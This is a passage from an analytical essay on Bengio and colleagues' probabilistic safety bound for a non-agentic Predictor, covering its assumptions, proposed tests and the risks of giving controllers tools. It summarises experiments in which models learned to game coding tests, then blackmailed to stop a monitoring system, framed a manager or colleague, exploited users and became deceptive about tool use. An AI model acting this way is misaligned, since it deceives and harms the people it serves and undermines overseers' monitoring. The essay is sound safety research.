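| High | 1 in a million | 2 | 2 in a million | 0% |
| Medium | 2 in a million | 4 | 8 in a million | 10% |
| Low | 5 in a million | 10 | 50 in a million | 90% |

R_shell is 5 in a million and C_bad is 10, so the limit is 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. The actual chance is about 46 in a million, which is the average of the last shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band. The limit holds because no band's share can exceed C_bad × R_shell after training, so the average over the bands can't either.

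If training multiplied the share in the low band by 200,000, the limit would be 1, so the theorem would rule out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on how small the two factors are.

Training routinely produces networks that are extremely rare among random ones, such as networks that can translate French, but it reaches them by lowering the loss. C_bad compares only networks with similar losses, so these examples don't show that it is large. Its size depends on whether training favours dangerous networks over equally accurate harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training directly favours them, because consequence invariance removes any signal about the effects of deployment. Training would favour dangerous networks only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the slope or curvature of the loss.

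### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one simplified version, a Predictor's error can point in any direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible query. If the direction is random and 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, those 100 contain about 1% of the squared error on average. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 5%, the argument's formula puts the share of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻⁸⁹.

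Two corrections raise this figure, one because several patterns of error might cause the harm, and the other because training might respond to features that happen to pick out dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of each correction to grow with the number of critical dimensions, here 100, and not with the total number. If each correction multiplied the share by e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³), the limit would rise to about 1 in 600. With 100,000 total dimensions and the same corrections, it would be below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. The number of possible queries is far larger than 100,000, so they expect the rarity of dangerous networks to outweigh the corrections.

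This simplified picture works least well for an inner optimizer, because a single cause could produce all its errors. Suppose one in a million equally accurate networks contains a planner with a harmful goal in the outside world and the ability to pursue it. R_shell is then at least one in a million, even if the harm takes 10,000 separate errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors must form the same rare pattern whatever produces them. But a network uses many of the same parts to answer every question, so its errors needn't be spread at random, and a pattern that looks very rare in the simplified picture may be fairly common among real networks.

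The paper acknowledges that the rarity in its theorem can disappear if harmful errors line up with changes that a network can make with little increase in loss. The theorem therefore does not establish how common inner optimizers with outside goals are among accurate networks, and nobody has measured this.

### What the theorem assumes and how to test it

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but not that either factor is small. They offer structural arguments for rarity but do not establish it for any particular harm, and they say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They also assume that the starting beliefs and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody has engineered them to make the ideal answers themselves steer events.

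A further assumption is that even the ideal Predictor would be safe over a long series of releases. Checking each release separately doesn't guarantee this. If each of 1,000 releases raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the total increase would be 10, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result that doesn't use C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal Predictor, so it is safe if the ideal one is. However, this result applies only in the limit of training, which no real network reaches.

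The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest errors, interactions among several Predictors, or agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, accurately describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also quotes a LawZero director calling the system "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", a claim that goes well beyond the theorem.

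Bengio and colleagues propose to test R_shell by producing many networks from independent random starts, sorting them into bands by loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare. But if researchers checked 3,000 networks from a band and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 networks in that band are dangerous.

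A companion test addresses C_bad. Researchers would take networks with the same loss and check whether gradients, curvature or other features that training responds to can predict which networks behave dangerously on a substitute task. If these features can, training might be concentrating on the dangerous networks. This test seems more practical because researchers need to find only a correlation, not a rare event.

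### Whether the theorem covers the Explainer

Formally, the theorem covers the Explainer, whose contributions count as part of the Predictor's output. If the Explainer's choice of statements led to enough underestimates of harm, the Predictor would count as dangerous.

The argument for a small C_bad is weaker for the Explainer, because it assumes an objective that rewards only closeness to the Bayesian answers, and the Explainer's objective might be different. If developers rewarded the Explainer for making the Predictor more certain, the Predictor could become overconfident. It would then usually underestimate harm, because most questions about harm start with a low probability. An action with a 3% chance of harm might receive an estimate of 0.5% and pass a guardrail set at 2%. The Predictor could underestimate harm in the same way on thousands of questions, producing coordinated errors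 without any inner optimizer or goal in the outside world.

Nor does the theorem limit what the Explainer's statements persuade people to do if the system shows them to users.

The Explainer's starting point matters too, since R_shell describes networks before training. Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, and the same precaution would make sense for the Explainer. An Explainer that started from a language model would keep whatever the model had learned from imitating people, though the model would be a convenient start for a component that writes sentences. Applying the theorem would then require a new estimate of R_shell for networks that start from that model.

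### Models that learned to cheat

Experiments with language models show that a narrow reward can have broad effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The instructions included hints about these cheats, and training rewarded the model for passing.

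Jose and Stastny then tested the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a system for monitoring AI from being introduced. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human manager for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. They combined these results with eight ratings from an automated audit into a misalignment score between 0 and 1. The five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and their misalignment rose as the cheating began. It did not rise this way in runs that never learned to cheat.

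Training had rewarded the model for passing tests, never for blackmail or false accusations. Harmful tendencies can therefore form without being rewarded. In the argument about controllers, the step from premise 4 to a lack of motive depends on the assumption that they can't.

In a variation on the experiment, the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. The reward was the same as in the original experiment, so the broader misbehaviour seems to depend on what the model associates with cheating. Human text contains a great deal about cheats, and a model trained on it may have learned that people who cheat in one way tend to misbehave in others.

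That association was hard to remove in advance. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. Its answers then favoured cheating, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated values may therefore poorly predict how later training will change it.

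Other results are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat under most settings when the instructions contained hints, but the effects on their other behaviour varied widely. When the team taught the cheats through artificial documents instead, one 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. Its average across six evaluations was much lower, at 12.8% and 10.0%, and the version that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The largest model, with 120 billion parameters, showed little increase in misalignment when it learned from hints. According to Jose and Stastny, the team also found no measurable benefit from describing cheating as acceptable,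 so the explanation based on associations is still uncertain.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a subtler effect in a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model and the comparison models all scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. But the model became more deceptive about tool use during training, while the comparison model became less so. An evaluation limited to blatant misconduct could miss such a change.

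Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied what happens when a model can earn high rewards by either safe or harmful means. They trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom were easy to exploit. Larger models exploited these users less in a therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more when giving general advice (+0.81). The researchers measured behaviour only within the training settings, so the results aren't evidence that goals spread beyond those settings. But they show that a reward compatible with good behaviour can still lead to harm, depending on the model and the setting, which is a reason not to assume that C_bad is small without measuring it.

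None of these experiments trained a controller of computation. All the models first learned from human text, which describes blackmail and dishonesty in detail, and all could act through text or tools. A stopping rule like BELT chooses between two options, and its own training contains no stories about people, so it has little from which to form a general habit of misconduct. If it learned to exploit a lenient grader by stopping early, it would probably stop too early elsewhere too. The experiments are much more relevant to an Explainer built from a language model, or to a reasoning model that controls the length of its own thinking.

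### Giving the controller tools later

A controller trained only on internal actions may not stay limited to them. Gwern argues that users want results, not advice, and that people slow automated systems down. If a human check takes half the time of every decision, making the rest of the system infinitely fast only doubles its speed. A company with a reliable controller therefore has a reason to let it search the web, run code or send messages directly.

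BELT could not use a new tool without retraining, because it has learned to choose only between stopping and continuing. A controller that writes sentences might use one as soon as its instructions described it, without needing a new goal. For example, its objective might be to improve the current forecast of whether a committee will approve a drug. With internal actions, it can only examine the evidence more carefully. With email, it could ask a committee member how the vote is likely to go, or try to persuade the member to vote as forecast. It would have a reason to ask if it had learned to bring forecasts closer to events, and a reason to persuade as well if it had learned to make forecasts and events agree by any means. Training without tools might never have revealed which of these it had learned.

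Retraining with live tools could also make the controller's score depend on outside events. Bengio and colleagues say training the Predictor through live interaction, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure to pursue consequences, which their design excludes. They leave designing an agent with tools to later work, although LawZero says its current research is moving in that direction.

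Tools also change the calculation behind the theorem. A harm that requires thousands of misleading probabilities without tools might require only one bad command with them, so many more controllers would count as dangerous. A low R_shell for a system that releases only numbers therefore doesn't imply a low R_shell for a system that can run code.

Before connecting the controller to real tools, engineers could give it simulated ones and vary what the tools can do. In the drug example, they could compare a version in which messages to the committee only return information with one in which the messages can also change votes. If the controller sends more persuasive messages when votes can change, and argues for whichever vote would make its forecast come true, it is pursuing an outcome in the world. The test is informative only if the controller can't tell that the committee is simulated.
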